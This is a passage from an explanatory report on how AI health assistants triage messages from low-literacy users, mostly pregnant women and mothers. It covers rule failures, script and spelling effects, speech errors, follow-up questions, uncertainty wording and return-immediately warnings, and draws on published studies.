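The negation check can cancel a match for a real emergency. Jha and colleagues do not report this failure, but it can be inferred from their description. If a woman writes "no money for transport and heavy bleeding", the bleeding rule matches the last two words. But "no" begins 27 characters earlier, within the 50-character window, so MATRI would cancel the match as if she had written "no heavy bleeding".

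Later steps might still catch her message. The similarity check has no negation window, though half of her sentence is about money, which would probably lower the score and could leave her with same-day advice. The language model would then very likely detect the bleeding. But the rule for heavy bleeding exists so that the warning doesn't depend on a model's judgement, and here it misses the bleeding because she mentioned that she is poor. MATRI could stop searching backwards for negations when it reaches "and" or a comma. For bleeding and seizures, it could also drop the negation check altogether, because a few more false alarms would do much less harm than one missed haemorrhage.

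In Hindi the check can fail in the opposite direction. "Heavy bleeding nahi ho rahi" means that there is no heavy bleeding, but the negative, "nahi", comes after the symptom. A check that looks only for English words before the symptom would miss it, and the woman would get an emergency warning for a symptom she had just ruled out. The published patterns are also all in English, and MATRI applies them to the original message rather than to a translation. Unless the full set includes Hindi phrases, MATRI would have to rely on the similarity score and the language model for a message entirely in Hindi. Still, the first layer escalated nearly as many messages in Hindi (31) as in English (36).

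Rules can also miss misspelled words. A pattern for "heavy bleeding" doesn't match "hevy bleding" unless an earlier step corrects the spelling. Adding common misspellings to the patterns takes little work, and a service with a few thousand old messages can use them to find the misspellings its users make.

Other disagreements are medical. MATRI's rules give same-day urgency to a baby who is moving less than usual, while clinicians at a Kenyan service call this an emergency. A woman who writes at nine in the evening may take "today" to mean tomorrow morning, so the lower rating could delay her care by a whole night. MATRI also isn't entirely consistent, because one of its same-day patterns covers a baby who is not moving at all, while its instructions to the language model list absent movement as an emergency. The second check may therefore overrule the first. A test can't settle which standard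 is right, because it scores MATRI against labels its own experts chose. MATRI could follow its rule perfectly and still, by the Kenyan standard, under-triage every woman whose baby is moving less than usual.

### Native script and Roman letters

Most people in India who type Hindi on a phone use Roman letters instead of the Hindi script, as in "khane me kya kya le skte hai" ("what can I eat"), and everyone spells the words a little differently. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects triage, using 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to a maternal-health charity in India in English, Hindi, Telugu, Kannada, Marathi, Punjabi and Nepali. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were in Roman letters, as were 383 of the 523 in Telugu.

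Annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, using guidelines that medical experts had helped write. Eight language models, whose prompts listed emergency symptoms, then did the same. The newest models date from 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. Annotators who independently labelled the same 200 messages agreed on 87.5% of them, so no model could be expected to match the labels perfectly.

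Khullar and colleagues measure performance with a weighted F1 score, which combines precision and recall for each label and gives more weight to common labels. The best models scored in the high 70s or low 80s out of 100 overall, and on average lost between 1 and 8 points when the message was in Roman letters. Some languages had much larger losses, up to 24 points. For example, Qwen3-80B, an open model, scored 81.8 on Kannada in its own script and 59.5 on Kannada in Roman letters.

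The two kinds of message came from different people, who might have had different problems. To rule this out, Khullar and colleagues took 453 prompts from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians had sorted by urgency, and had GPT-4o write each one in both scripts. The Roman version still scored 5.4 points lower on average, even though the content was identical. The test probably overstates the models' performance a little, since GPT-4o's spelling is likely to be more regular than real users'.

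An average score hides which mistakes the models make. These are the rates for four of the best models on the real messages:

| | English | Native script | Roman letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, labelled emergency | 68.1% | 66.8% | 65.4% |
| Emergency, labelled non-emergency | 16.1% | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency, labelled too vague | 15.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled correctly | 77.3% | 83.4% | 67.4% |
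| Non-emergency, labelled emergency | 2.5% | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency, labelled too vague | 20.2% | 12.8% | 25.2% |

The models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in either script. They dismissed fewer emergencies as harmless when the message was in Roman letters, because they more often called them too vague. That is safer if the assistant responds to a vague message by asking a question or calling a nurse, since the woman may still get help. A generic answer would leave her no better off than a dismissal.

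Writing in Roman letters makes sorting worse mainly for routine messages. The false-alarm rate nearly doubles, from 3.8% to 7.4%. The service in the earlier example, which receives 9,800 routine messages and 200 urgent ones a day, would have about 725 false alarms instead of 370, and precision would fall from 26% to 15%. One in four routine questions would also be marked too vague, so the assistant would, for example, ask a woman about her symptoms when she only wanted to know what to eat.

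Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly 2 million extra triage errors at this charity. They multiply the 41 million people it has reached by the 56% of messages in Roman letters and an average loss of 8.6%, which assumes one message per person. Judging by the table, most of the errors would be routine questions that a model classified as vague or urgent, and very few would be missed emergencies.

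The models also missed about a third of the emergencies in every script, including English, which is more worrying. This result isn't directly comparable with MATRI's 97%, which appears far better, because the two tests define an emergency differently. Khullar and colleagues' instructions count any back pain, headache or dizziness as an emergency, while MATRI treats mild back pain as routine. They also used real messages, which can leave out information, while MATRI's test messages came from profiles that describe a clear set of symptoms.

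### Understanding a message but misjudging it

A model can get a message's urgency wrong because it misreads the words or because it misjudges what they mean for the patient. To separate these causes, Khullar and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, write out its reasoning. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning showed that Qwen had understood the message, regardless of whether it got the urgency right. Human judges agreed with GPT-5.1 about 86% of the time.

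When Qwen3-32B mislabelled real Hindi messages written in Roman letters, it had understood the message in 73% of cases. The figure was 47% for Punjabi, 39% for Marathi, 34% for Nepali, 26% for Telugu and 19% for Kannada. The paper's main conclusion, that models understand what the user means but fail to act on it, therefore fits the Hindi errors well and the Kannada errors poorly, since the model usually hadn't understood the Kannada messages it mislabelled. On the tidier HealthBench messages, the conclusion fits four of the six languages.

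A woman seven months pregnant wrote in Punjabi that she couldn't feel the baby move ("bache di hulchul mehsoos nahi hori"). The model misread this as a question about a seven-month-old baby who wasn't moving. Both versions sound alarming, so she might still get an urgent reply, but it would tell her to examine the baby as if it had already been born.

Even when the model correctly interpreted both versions of a HealthBench message, it scored lower on the Roman-script version (70.9) than on the native-script version (74.8). The gap was 11 points in Kannada, 9 in Marathi and zero in Punjabi. One of these messages came from someone with stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, and the model assigned the two versions different levels of urgency. Qwen3-32B also changed its answer more often on Roman text when Khullar and colleagues varied its temperature, which controls how random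 its output is.

These two failures need different remedies. When a model identifies the symptoms correctly, it can list them in plain English and a fixed rule can assign the label, so that fever after surgery is always labeled the same way. The service could also train a classifier on its own messages. Neither helps if the model misreads the symptoms, because the rule would then be applied to the wrong ones. For Kannada and Telugu, a service needs either a model that reads the language better or a person who does.

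Small models have the same difficulty when they write replies. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026) asked six models health questions in English and in Hausa, a major West African language, and raters scored the answers for clinical correctness. The average score for malaria fell from 1.25 in English to 0.15 in Hausa, for tuberculosis from 1.67 to 0.33, and for sickle cell disease from 1.85 to −0.30. One small model answered a substantial minority of the Hausa questions in Swahili, an unrelated East African language. Two models with extra medical training did respectably in English but lost that advantage in Hausa. The one frontier model in the study wrote fluent Hausa that agreed with the guidelines, so the language is no obstacle. But a service that picks a small model to save money, or to run it without an internet connection, shouldn't assume that the results of an English safety test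 apply to its users.

### Rewriting the message before sorting it

To improve triage of messages in Roman script, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o convert them back into native script. This raised GPT-4o's own triage score from 75.9 to 80.1 and Qwen3-80B's from 70.5 to 78.0. Translating the messages into English raised the scores less, to 78.9 and 77.1. Translation slightly lowered the scores for messages already in native script. A translator has to choose an English word for every symptom, and a phrase that a Marathi speaker would find alarming may come out as mild.

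Jha and colleagues found a similar loss when they translated questions into English before searching the guidelines. On a scale from 1 (best) to 3, an automated judge rated the flagging of emergencies at 1.28 with translation and 1.24 without it. The difference is small, but MATRI now searches in the original language. Its similarity check still uses an English translation, so a mistranslated symptom could lower the score that determines whether the user gets a warning.

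Rewriting every message can also make the model miss more emergencies even as its average score improves. Khullar and colleagues tested a prompt that told the model to restore the native script and reason step by step before choosing a label. When GPT-4o did this for all the messages in Roman script, its score rose from 75.9 to 77.7, but its recall of emergencies fell from 64.3% to 51.7%. A team that looked only at the average score would have adopted the change and missed about 13 more of every 100 emergencies.

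A selective version avoided this. GPT-4o first labelled every message as written, then rewrote only those it had called too vague, about a quarter of them. Emergency recall on Roman messages rose to 69.3%, and the overall score to 82.5. Qwen3-80B's recall rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. Recall can't fall because a message that the first pass labels an emergency keeps that label, so the second pass can only add emergencies. Any service can apply the same safeguard to its own clean-up steps by letting them raise a message's urgency but never lower it.

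### Typos, hesitation and dramatic wording

Two people can also describe the same symptom quite differently in the same language. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing style changes the advice a model gives. They took health questions from Reddit and fictional cancer cases written by GPT-4, changed the style but not the medical facts, and gave both versions to four older models, including GPT-4. They recorded whether each answer advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. A model's answers vary a little even when the text stays the same, so they subtracted that variation.

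The table gives the results for advice on managing at home, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| Hesitant wording | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Colourful wording | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |

The last column covers only the cases with a clinician's answer. Typos changed the advice fairly often, but the shift towards less care was too small to distinguish from chance. Writing everything in lower case, as many people do on a phone, had a clearer effect in that direction. MIT News' article on the study, *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, reported a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to self-manage. In the paper, that range refers to changes in either direction,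 and advice to stay at home increased by about 5 points.

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared five models with ten physicians on the same three decisions and found the opposite tendency. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewording often made this worse. Before any rewording, though, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more than individual physicians did (90.5%). In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), models also recommended visits and tests in the fictional cancer cases far more often than clinicians did, possibly because cancer is serious enough to prompt cautious recommendations.

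The two findings are compatible. In the 2025 study, only a small part of the changes seen with typos were towards less care, which suggests that many of the others were towards more care. The studies also tested different models, and the 2025 study took the advice from free-text replies to patients, while the 2026 study asked for a plain yes or no. For a health assistant, the instability of the advice matters more than the direction of the changes, because two women with the same bleeding could get different advice depending on how they write.

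The 2026 study reworded messages very slightly. The hesitant version of a message added a word or two such as "maybe" or "I think", and the colourful one added "really" or "very". Such words can carry medical information, since "very painful" is worse than "painful", so Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where rewording did not change the physicians' majority decision. The physicians' accuracy on these cases barely changed, but GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient needed a visit fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the message sounded hesitant. Averaged over all the rewordings, including changes to the patient's gender, Qwen2.5-32B lost 13 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14. MedGemma, a medical model, lost only 1.3, but it was the least accurate to begin with.

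These models are old, and newer ones may be more consistent. Software altered the messages, and the typos it added don't look much like the spelling of someone who writes by ear. The 2025 study excluded conditions specific to one sex, so it didn't cover pregnancy. Still, a woman who has learned to defer to medical staff is likely to write "sorry to disturb, maybe small bleeding", and hesitant wording was one of the things that changed the models' advice.

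A fixed rule for detecting convulsions works the same way however timid the message is, but a single wrong letter can stop it from matching. This is a good reason to run rules and a language model together, as MATRI does, and to escalate if either finds an emergency. The combination produces more false alarms than either alone, which a service with few nurses has to weigh.

### Messages that arrive as speech

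Software has to turn voice notes into text before a triage system can read them. The usual measure of its mistakes is the word error rate, which is the number of words the software got wrong, left out or invented, divided by the number of words the person said. In *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), most systems averaged above 40% on medical speech in African-accented English, and two large general-purpose models exceeded 80%. The best system, which was built for African accents, averaged 15.3%.

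Even a 15.3% error rate is high for a short message. If errors fell on words at random, a five-word message such as "blood coming since morning help" would come through intact about 44% of the time, and only 8% of the time at an error rate of 40%. These figures are rough because real errors tend to cluster. The harm also depends on which word is lost, since losing "blood" makes an emergency look like a vague complaint, while losing "since" does no harm.

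The word error rate gives both mistakes the same weight, and it also counts some differences that aren't mistakes. In *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages* (2025), an evaluator who reviewed Hausa transcripts found that several supposed errors were only differences in special characters or spelling, such as "makaroni" for "macaroni". *WAXAL* (2026), which describes a large collection of African speech, uses a scoring guide meant to correct for this. The guide treats differences of dialect, spelling or tone marks as harmless if the word is still clear in context, and errors that change the meaning as critical.

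Tone marks are difficult to handle because in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria and Benin, the pitch of a syllable can change a word's meaning. The instructions for native-speaker reviewers in *WaxalNet* (2026) include a sample assessment that describes three speech systems as weak on Yoruba tone and on switches into English and Pidgin. A reader can usually work out the right word from the rest of a long sentence, but a five-word message offers much less context, and a triage rule that searches for exact words uses none.

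A guide for triage would be narrower still, counting only transcription errors that change how urgent a message seems. The *WAXAL* guide rates replacing "bleeding" with another word for bleeding as critical, because it sounds nothing like what the person said, but the woman would get the same warning. Dropping "not" changes one short word and could reverse the decision. A service can measure these errors by having people correctly transcribe a sample of voice notes, running both the human and automatic transcripts through its triage, and counting how often the urgency changes. The African studies measure transcription but not triage, so they don't show how many emergencies are missed because of transcription errors.

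One-word answers are especially easy to mishear. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026), about a clinical assistant that talks to patients by phone, describes software mistaking the Spanish "sí" ("yes") for the letter C or the English word "see", and notes that this can lead to a wrong clinical confirmation. The assistant tracks which language the caller is speaking and keeps the safety information in English, Spanish and Arabic at once, so it isn't lost when the caller switches languages. A simpler service could ask the caller to press 1 if she is bleeding heavily and 2 if she isn't, which works in any language and on any phone.

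## Asking for missing information and saying what is uncertain

A message may leave out the detail that decides how urgent it is, even when the assistant reads it correctly. In an Oxford-led trial, two people acted out the same case, a bleed around the brain, and described it to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and the model told that person to seek emergency care. It told the other to lie down in a dark room.

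Asking how the headache began might have prevented this. But questions take time, some users never answer them, and something usually remains unknown. The assistant then has to word its reply so that the user still knows what to do.

### What happened when people consulted a model

Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios and agreed on the right action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Each participant worked through one or two scenarios as if the symptoms were their own. The researchers randomly assigned participants to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly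 a search engine or the National Health Service website.

The models chose the right action in 56.3% of cases on average when given the full scenarios directly, compared with 20% for guessing. People using the same models chose it in fewer than 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group, and tended to underestimate how serious the case was.

| | Right action, model alone | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in a conversation |
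|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the model included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group did better. The model could identify a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but it mentioned one in only about 69% of conversations, and half of those mentions never reached the user's final answer. Some information never reached the model, and more was lost between the model's replies and the users' answers.

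To see why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the first message contained only part of the information needed to recognise the condition. Seven of those 16 people mentioned further symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model, but the other nine never did. One person with gallstones didn't tell the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

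Asking better questions would not have prevented every error, because the models chose the wrong action in almost half of the cases even when given the whole scenario. These models are old, and current ones have more medical knowledge, but that may not help much with a symptom nobody mentions. In this trial, performance on exam questions or with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare.

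### From British volunteers to rural mothers

The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They spoke English, could complete an online survey, and had the symptoms in front of them in writing. If people like that leave out much of the relevant information, someone who writes five words at a time will probably leave out at least as much, but the trial doesn't show how much more.

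In other respects, the British study may be a poor guide. Its participants had only a page of text, while a mother with a sick baby can look again when the assistant asks whether he is drinking. The study also found the chatbot no better than a good public website in the reader's own language. A woman whose alternative is a neighbour's opinion might still benefit from it.

Evidence from poorer places is thin. *Access before literacy* describes a review of research on people who seek health information from AI, in which only one study came from Africa, and its participants were Nigerian university students. Two newer trials come closer to the question:

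- In Lahore, Pakistan, researchers are comparing ordinary GPT-4o with a version that must ask about the patient's history before it suggests anything, and must then set out the possible causes, their likelihood and a recommended action. According to Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, the trial began in July 2026 with a target of 220 people, and should finish in July 2027.
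- In China, a trial of 6,360 people compared DeepSeek with search engines on 48 written cases. Syfrah (2025), a directory of clinical trials, lists it as completed in July 2025, without results. The participants had to have a good record on an online survey platform, so they too were practised readers.

A third trial included more rural people but had a different aim. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, studied 2,113 people in 11 Chinese provinces, 59% of them rural. Everyone used the same chatbot, P&P Care, but half first had lessons with videos of 30 seconds or less, including one on how to begin a conversation. The idea for that video came from an older woman. According to *Building a primary care chatbot with people, not for them*, she was less afraid of a wrong answer than of not knowing how to start.

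People who had the lessons wrote more, and raters scored their conversations as showing more awareness of their own health needs (2.95 against 2.34). The gain was larger for people over 40 and smaller for rural people. Li and colleagues didn't test whether anyone chose the right level of care, so the trial supports teaching people how to describe a problem, for instance at enrolment, but doesn't change the Oxford result.

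*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) studied use outside a trial. It collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and used another model to rate the safety of 15,555 health conversations. Roughly one in five included a high-risk reply, and the share was between 33% and 48% for questions about symptoms or an existing condition. Common faults included missing safety warnings and failure to refer the user to a professional. The users were paid crowd workers, and the ratings are a model's estimates of risk, not actual harm.

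### When a question is worth its delay

The assistant should ask a question only if an answer could change what it does next. In the case of the woman with a headache at 34 weeks, suppose 4% of women who send such a message have an emergency. With the penalties used earlier (100 for a missed emergency, 2 for a needless trip), and assuming everyone follows the advice, the assistant should advise urgent care when the chance of an emergency is above about 2%. Her chance is 4%, so it would send her.

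It could first ask whether her eyesight is blurred. Suppose that three quarters of the women with an emergency would say yes, and so would a tenth of the others. For 1,000 women, the answers come out like this:

| Eyesight blurred? | Emergency | No emergency | Risk after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30 | 96 | 24% |
| No | 10 | 864 | 1.1% |

Sending all 1,000 women causes 1,920 units of harm through needless trips. Asking first and sending only those who say yes causes 1,192 units, of which 192 come from needless trips and 1,000 from the ten missed emergencies. Asking first therefore reduces harm by 728 units, minus any harm the delay does to the 30 women who have an emergency and say yes. It is worthwhile as long as the delay does each of them less than about a quarter of the harm of a missed emergency.

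If her first message had been alarming enough to put the risk at 40%, a "no" would lower it only to about 16%, still far above the 2% threshold. The assistant would send her for care whatever she answered, so asking would only delay her. With these invented figures, asking about eyesight is useful when the risk is between about 0.3% and 6.7%. A danger sign normally puts the risk well above that range, so the assistant should send the urgent advice first and ask its questions while the family is getting ready to leave, when the answers may still help a nurse.

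The assistant also needs a rule for unanswered questions. If it treats silence as a "no", referring everyone would work better once more than about a quarter of the women fail to reply. Treating silence as a "yes" after a few minutes avoids this problem. Silence is likely on rural networks. In an early pilot of P&P Care, the connection kept failing in mountainous areas, and only 4 of 10 people there finished their consultation before engineers reworked the system.

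The service can answer some of its own questions from a user's earlier chats. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had their conversations rated a second time, with the rater now knowing what each user had revealed in earlier chats. About a quarter of the conversations first rated safe were then rated unsafe for that particular user. An assistant that already has a record of how many weeks pregnant a woman is and of her history of high blood pressure shouldn't ask for these details again, and it certainly shouldn't answer without taking them into account.

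### How well models choose their questions

Interviewing the user improves a model's diagnosis. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 US Fitbit app users to five versions of a symptom chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do, and the other four asked follow-up questions. In conversations that clinicians reviewed, the versions that asked questions were on average about 28% more accurate at including the right diagnosis among five suggestions.

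Standard questions from medical training did as well as questions the model improvised (77.5% and 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance). This is encouraging for a service that wants clinicians to control what the assistant asks. But the study measured diagnosis, and a danger sign justifies referral even without a diagnosis.

People also seem willing to answer questions if they notice them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), Americans discussed their own health problems with versions of Google's Gemini. In the first study, eight of ten participants preferred a version that asked questions for four turns before it answered. In the second, the model's questions came in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten participants directly answered them. One participant thought the questions were rhetorical.

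The team then trained a version to ask questions consistently, and moved its answers into a side column so that the questions stood alone. The 130 people who compared it with ordinary Gemini found it more helpful and better suited to their situation, but no easier to use or more efficient. A basic phone has no side column, so the nearest equivalent is to send the question as a separate short message, with nothing after it.

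Picking the right question is harder than asking one. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) showed three recent models 50 synthetic patient cases, each at four stages of completeness. At each stage, the models could diagnose, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a clinician. At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. When all the information had been provided, Qwen still asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini made a diagnosis in 92% of them.

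Yang and Wu also compared the facts Qwen asked for with facts picked at random from the same patient's record. Qwen diagnosed 68% of patients after receiving a fact it had asked for, and 57% after receiving a random one. The share of patients it diagnosed correctly rose less, from 38% to 44%, and neither difference was statistically significant. About a third of the diagnoses it made were wrong in both cases. An extra answer may therefore make a model more likely to give a diagnosis without making that diagnosis much more reliable, which is a problem if the model is deciding whether to call a nurse.

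*ELICITED* (2026) tests how models question patients before assigning an urgency level. It found that the models differed mainly in the later rounds, after they had asked the obvious questions, and that the value of the answers depended on which facts the model obtained as well as how many. *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025) found that models left to run a long questionnaire repeated questions or stopped too early. It proposes using a program to control the order while the model handles the language. Yang and Wu note that in an earlier benchmark, MediQ, simply telling a model to ask more questions made diagnoses worse. In *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), Sun, Yu and colleagues gave a model a structured map of medical knowledge, and it found 5% to 8% more of the relevant questions than earlier methods did.

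A service can avoid most of this for danger signs, because clinicians have already settled the few questions that matter. The model can put the questions in the user's language and interpret the replies, while an ordinary program decides which question comes next and when to stop.

### Questions for a feverish baby

Suppose a mother writes "baby hot since night what to give". Her message already shows that the fever is recent, so the assistant needn't ask how long it has lasted. It does need to know whether she is with the baby, because someone typing from the market can't check anything. After that it asks one thing at a time:

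| Question | What a "yes" means |
|---|---|
| Is he less than 2 months old? | Go now. WHO's chart treats fever at this age as a danger sign in itself |
| Put him to the breast or offer a drink. Is he unable to take any? | Go now |
| Touch him and say his name. Is he very hard to wake? | Go now |
| Since he got hot, has his body gone stiff, or have his arms and legs jerked? | Go now |
| Does everything he swallows come back up? | Go now |

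Over five short exchanges, she replies that he is eight months old, is sucking well, woke up and cried, and has had no fits or vomiting. If she had said yes to any danger sign, the assistant would have stopped asking and sent her to a facility.

Each question is about something the mother can see or try within a minute, and none requires a thermometer or a medical term. "Is he lethargic?" would be a poor question because it uses a medical term and doesn't describe something she can quickly see or try. "Yes" means danger for every question, so the assistant won't misunderstand a one-word answer because one question was worded the opposite way. If she replies "don't know" about drinking, the assistant asks her to try giving him a drink again now, and if she is still unsure, it counts the answer as a "yes".

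The assistant leaves out questions whose answers wouldn't change the action. A runny nose might help explain the fever, but he would need the same care with or without one. The medicine she has given him matters for the next dose, so the assistant can ask about it once the urgent part is over.

If the user would rather speak than type, a voice call could ask the same questions. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a voice agent that enrols Hindi-speaking mothers in a health programme in rural Maharashtra. It cites a 2009 experiment in which both low-literate and literate users finished more tasks by speaking than by pressing keys. But other early users preferred pressing keys to using poor speech recognition. For a question about convulsions, it seems sensible to accept a spoken answer and have the caller confirm it with a key.

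### "I don't know what this is" and "I don't know whether you should go"

After those five answers, the cause of the baby's fever is still uncertain. It could be a cold or malaria. The assistant can still tell her what to do, because where malaria is common, a baby with a fever needs a malaria test today whatever the cause turns out to be. Uncertainty about the cause is normal, and the assistant can state it in half a sentence.

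It is much more serious when the assistant doesn't know whether she should go to the clinic. This happens when she can't tell whether he is drinking, or when her answers contradict each other. The assistant should never leave her with that uncertainty, since she has even less information than it does. It can ask one more question, bring in a nurse, or recommend the safer action. If it brings in a nurse, the message needs a deadline: "A nurse will call you before 8 o'clock. If she has not called by then, take him to the clinic."

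Here are three replies to the mother whose baby showed no danger signs:

| | Message |
|---|---|
| Vague | Fever in infants can have many causes, including viral infection, teething and malaria. Monitor your baby closely and consult a healthcare professional if symptoms persist or worsen. |
| Over-confident | This is a normal viral fever. Give paracetamol and plenty to drink. He will be better in two or three days. |
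| Usable | Take him to the clinic or health worker today for a malaria test. Only a test can show if it is malaria. Keep breastfeeding. Go at once, even at night, if he cannot drink, has a fit or is very hard to wake. |

The vague message is accurate, but it leaves every decision to her. It doesn't explain how long "persist" is or what "worsen" looks like in a baby. She also has to choose among three causes, which the Oxford trial suggests would be hard. The models in that trial mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. The participants' own final lists were 39% right, so they could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad.

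Models seem to use this style when the user appears to be a layperson. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) gave 41 models the same mental health cases, written as if from a clinician, a relative or the patient. Many gave the clinician something like a colleague's opinion and gave the others hedged, simplified advice. Low-literacy users need simplified advice, but it should state clearly what to do even when the diagnosis is uncertain.

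The over-confident message is short and clear, and its diagnosis may well be correct. But if the illness is malaria, a mother who has been promised recovery in three days has a reason to wait two days before seeking help. A confident tone also persuades people. When Bean and colleagues asked participants to justify their choices, one explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

A service can't rely on its users to complain about either message. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from three chatbots. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, including in how they handled urgency and how much harm they might do, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. The lay sample was tiny, and mostly young and European, but a high satisfaction score is still weak evidence that the advice was safe.

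### Words, numbers, pictures and sound

Words for probability mean different things to different people. European medicine leaflets call a side effect "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 users, but many readers think "common" means far more often than that. Numbers are more precise, but percentages are difficult for someone who left school early. "4 out of 100 women" is easier to picture than "4%", particularly if every comparison uses the same 100 women.

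For an urgent decision, though, the probability may be the wrong thing to tell the user. The woman with the headache had a 4% risk, so "it is probably nothing serious" would be accurate, but it would also encourage her to stay at home when her risk is above the threshold for going. The assistant has already weighed the risk, so she needs to be told what to do and why the trip is worth making even if it probably turns out to be unnecessary: "Most headaches like this are harmless. A few are dangerous for you and the baby, and only a blood pressure check can tell. Go today."

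Plain language mostly means putting the action first and using callers' own words, such as "fit" for convulsion. It also means leaving things out. The usable message above has three warning signs. A complete list might have ten, and a mother who has to remember ten may forget the one that matters.

A drawing can show a sign of illness that is hard to describe, such as a baby too floppy to hold up his head. It has to appear next to the instruction it illustrates, because a picture of a sleeping baby could mean "let him rest" as easily as "he is hard to wake". The only way to find out how mothers will understand the drawing is to show it to some of them and ask what they would do.

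Voice replies help people who can't read. In a Beijing pilot of P&P Care, 12 of 20 patients preferred to use voice, mainly older people and those with low literacy, and the team added speech input. A listener can't skim, so a spoken reply should open with the instruction, such as "Take him to the clinic today", and end soon after. A voice note is better than a call in one way, because a woman can replay it or play it to the husband who has the money for the fare. Some women avoid voice for private questions, so the service should let each user choose.

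### Asking the user to repeat the plan

Clinicians have long used teach-back to catch instructions that sound clear but aren't. They ask the patient to repeat the plan in her own words, and if she leaves something out, they explain it differently and ask again. Asking "Do you understand?" is less reliable because people who are confused or embarrassed tend to say yes.

An assistant could do this by asking one question after the usable message, such as "What will you do if he stops drinking tonight?" If the mother replies that she will give him water and see how he is in the morning, she has misunderstood the most important line. The assistant can then send that line again by itself ("Do not wait for morning. Go at once.") and repeat the question. A second wrong answer is a good reason for a person to phone her. Someone who understands the plan but thinks the symptoms are too mild to act on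 needs a different kind of reply.

Typing out a plan is hard for someone who writes five words at a time, so she should be able to answer by voice. Buttons are even easier, but they show less about what she understood. A mother who picks "go at once" from two options may only have recognised the phrase she read a minute ago. Teach-back also takes time, so urgent advice should not depend on it. If a woman is bleeding, her family should already be on the way to hospital, and the assistant should check only that they know which one to go to.

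### When to come back

Return-immediately advice lists the changes that mean a user should seek care at once, even if they were first told to wait. WHO's childhood-illness chart gives health workers three such signs for every child they send home: the child can't drink or breastfeed, becomes sicker, or develops a fever. The chart adds fast or difficult breathing for a child with a cough, and blood in the stool for a child with diarrhoea.

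This advice matters more than its place at the end of a message suggests. In the earlier example, ten of the 874 women with normal eyesight still had an emergency, and those ten accounted for 1,000 of the 1,192 units of harm. If the right warning brought half of them back in time, the total would fall to 692, a reduction that a better first question is unlikely to match with so little effort.

Models do this badly when they write freely. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 and two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three rated some cases as less urgent than they were and left out some warning signs, especially in acute cases. A service can avoid these omissions by having experts write the return signs for each complaint and having the program add them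 to the reply, whatever the model has written.

The mother then has to remember them. The message stays on the phone, but her husband may own the phone and take it with him when he goes out. One standard measure in WHO's childhood-illness programme is whether caregivers can name at least two signs that a child needs care at once. A service could ask a sample of its users the same question a day later, which would be more informative than a delivery receipt.

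An assistant can also ask again later, which a clinic usually can't do. A message at bedtime ("Is he still drinking?") checks the most important sign again at the hour when the user is most likely to decide to wait until morning. On WhatsApp, a follow-up the next day may fall outside the 24-hour limit, so the service should have an approved version of the message ready.

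## Keeping to urgent advice when the user objects

A woman can understand the advice to go to hospital and still not want to go. She may reply that it is late, the hospital is far and the bleeding has nearly stopped. Playing down a symptom she has already reported, without adding any clinical information, is called minimisation. If the assistant then softens or withdraws urgent advice that was correct, it has de-escalated. She may be worse off than if she had never asked, because she now has permission to wait.

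### Three assistants and their simulated users

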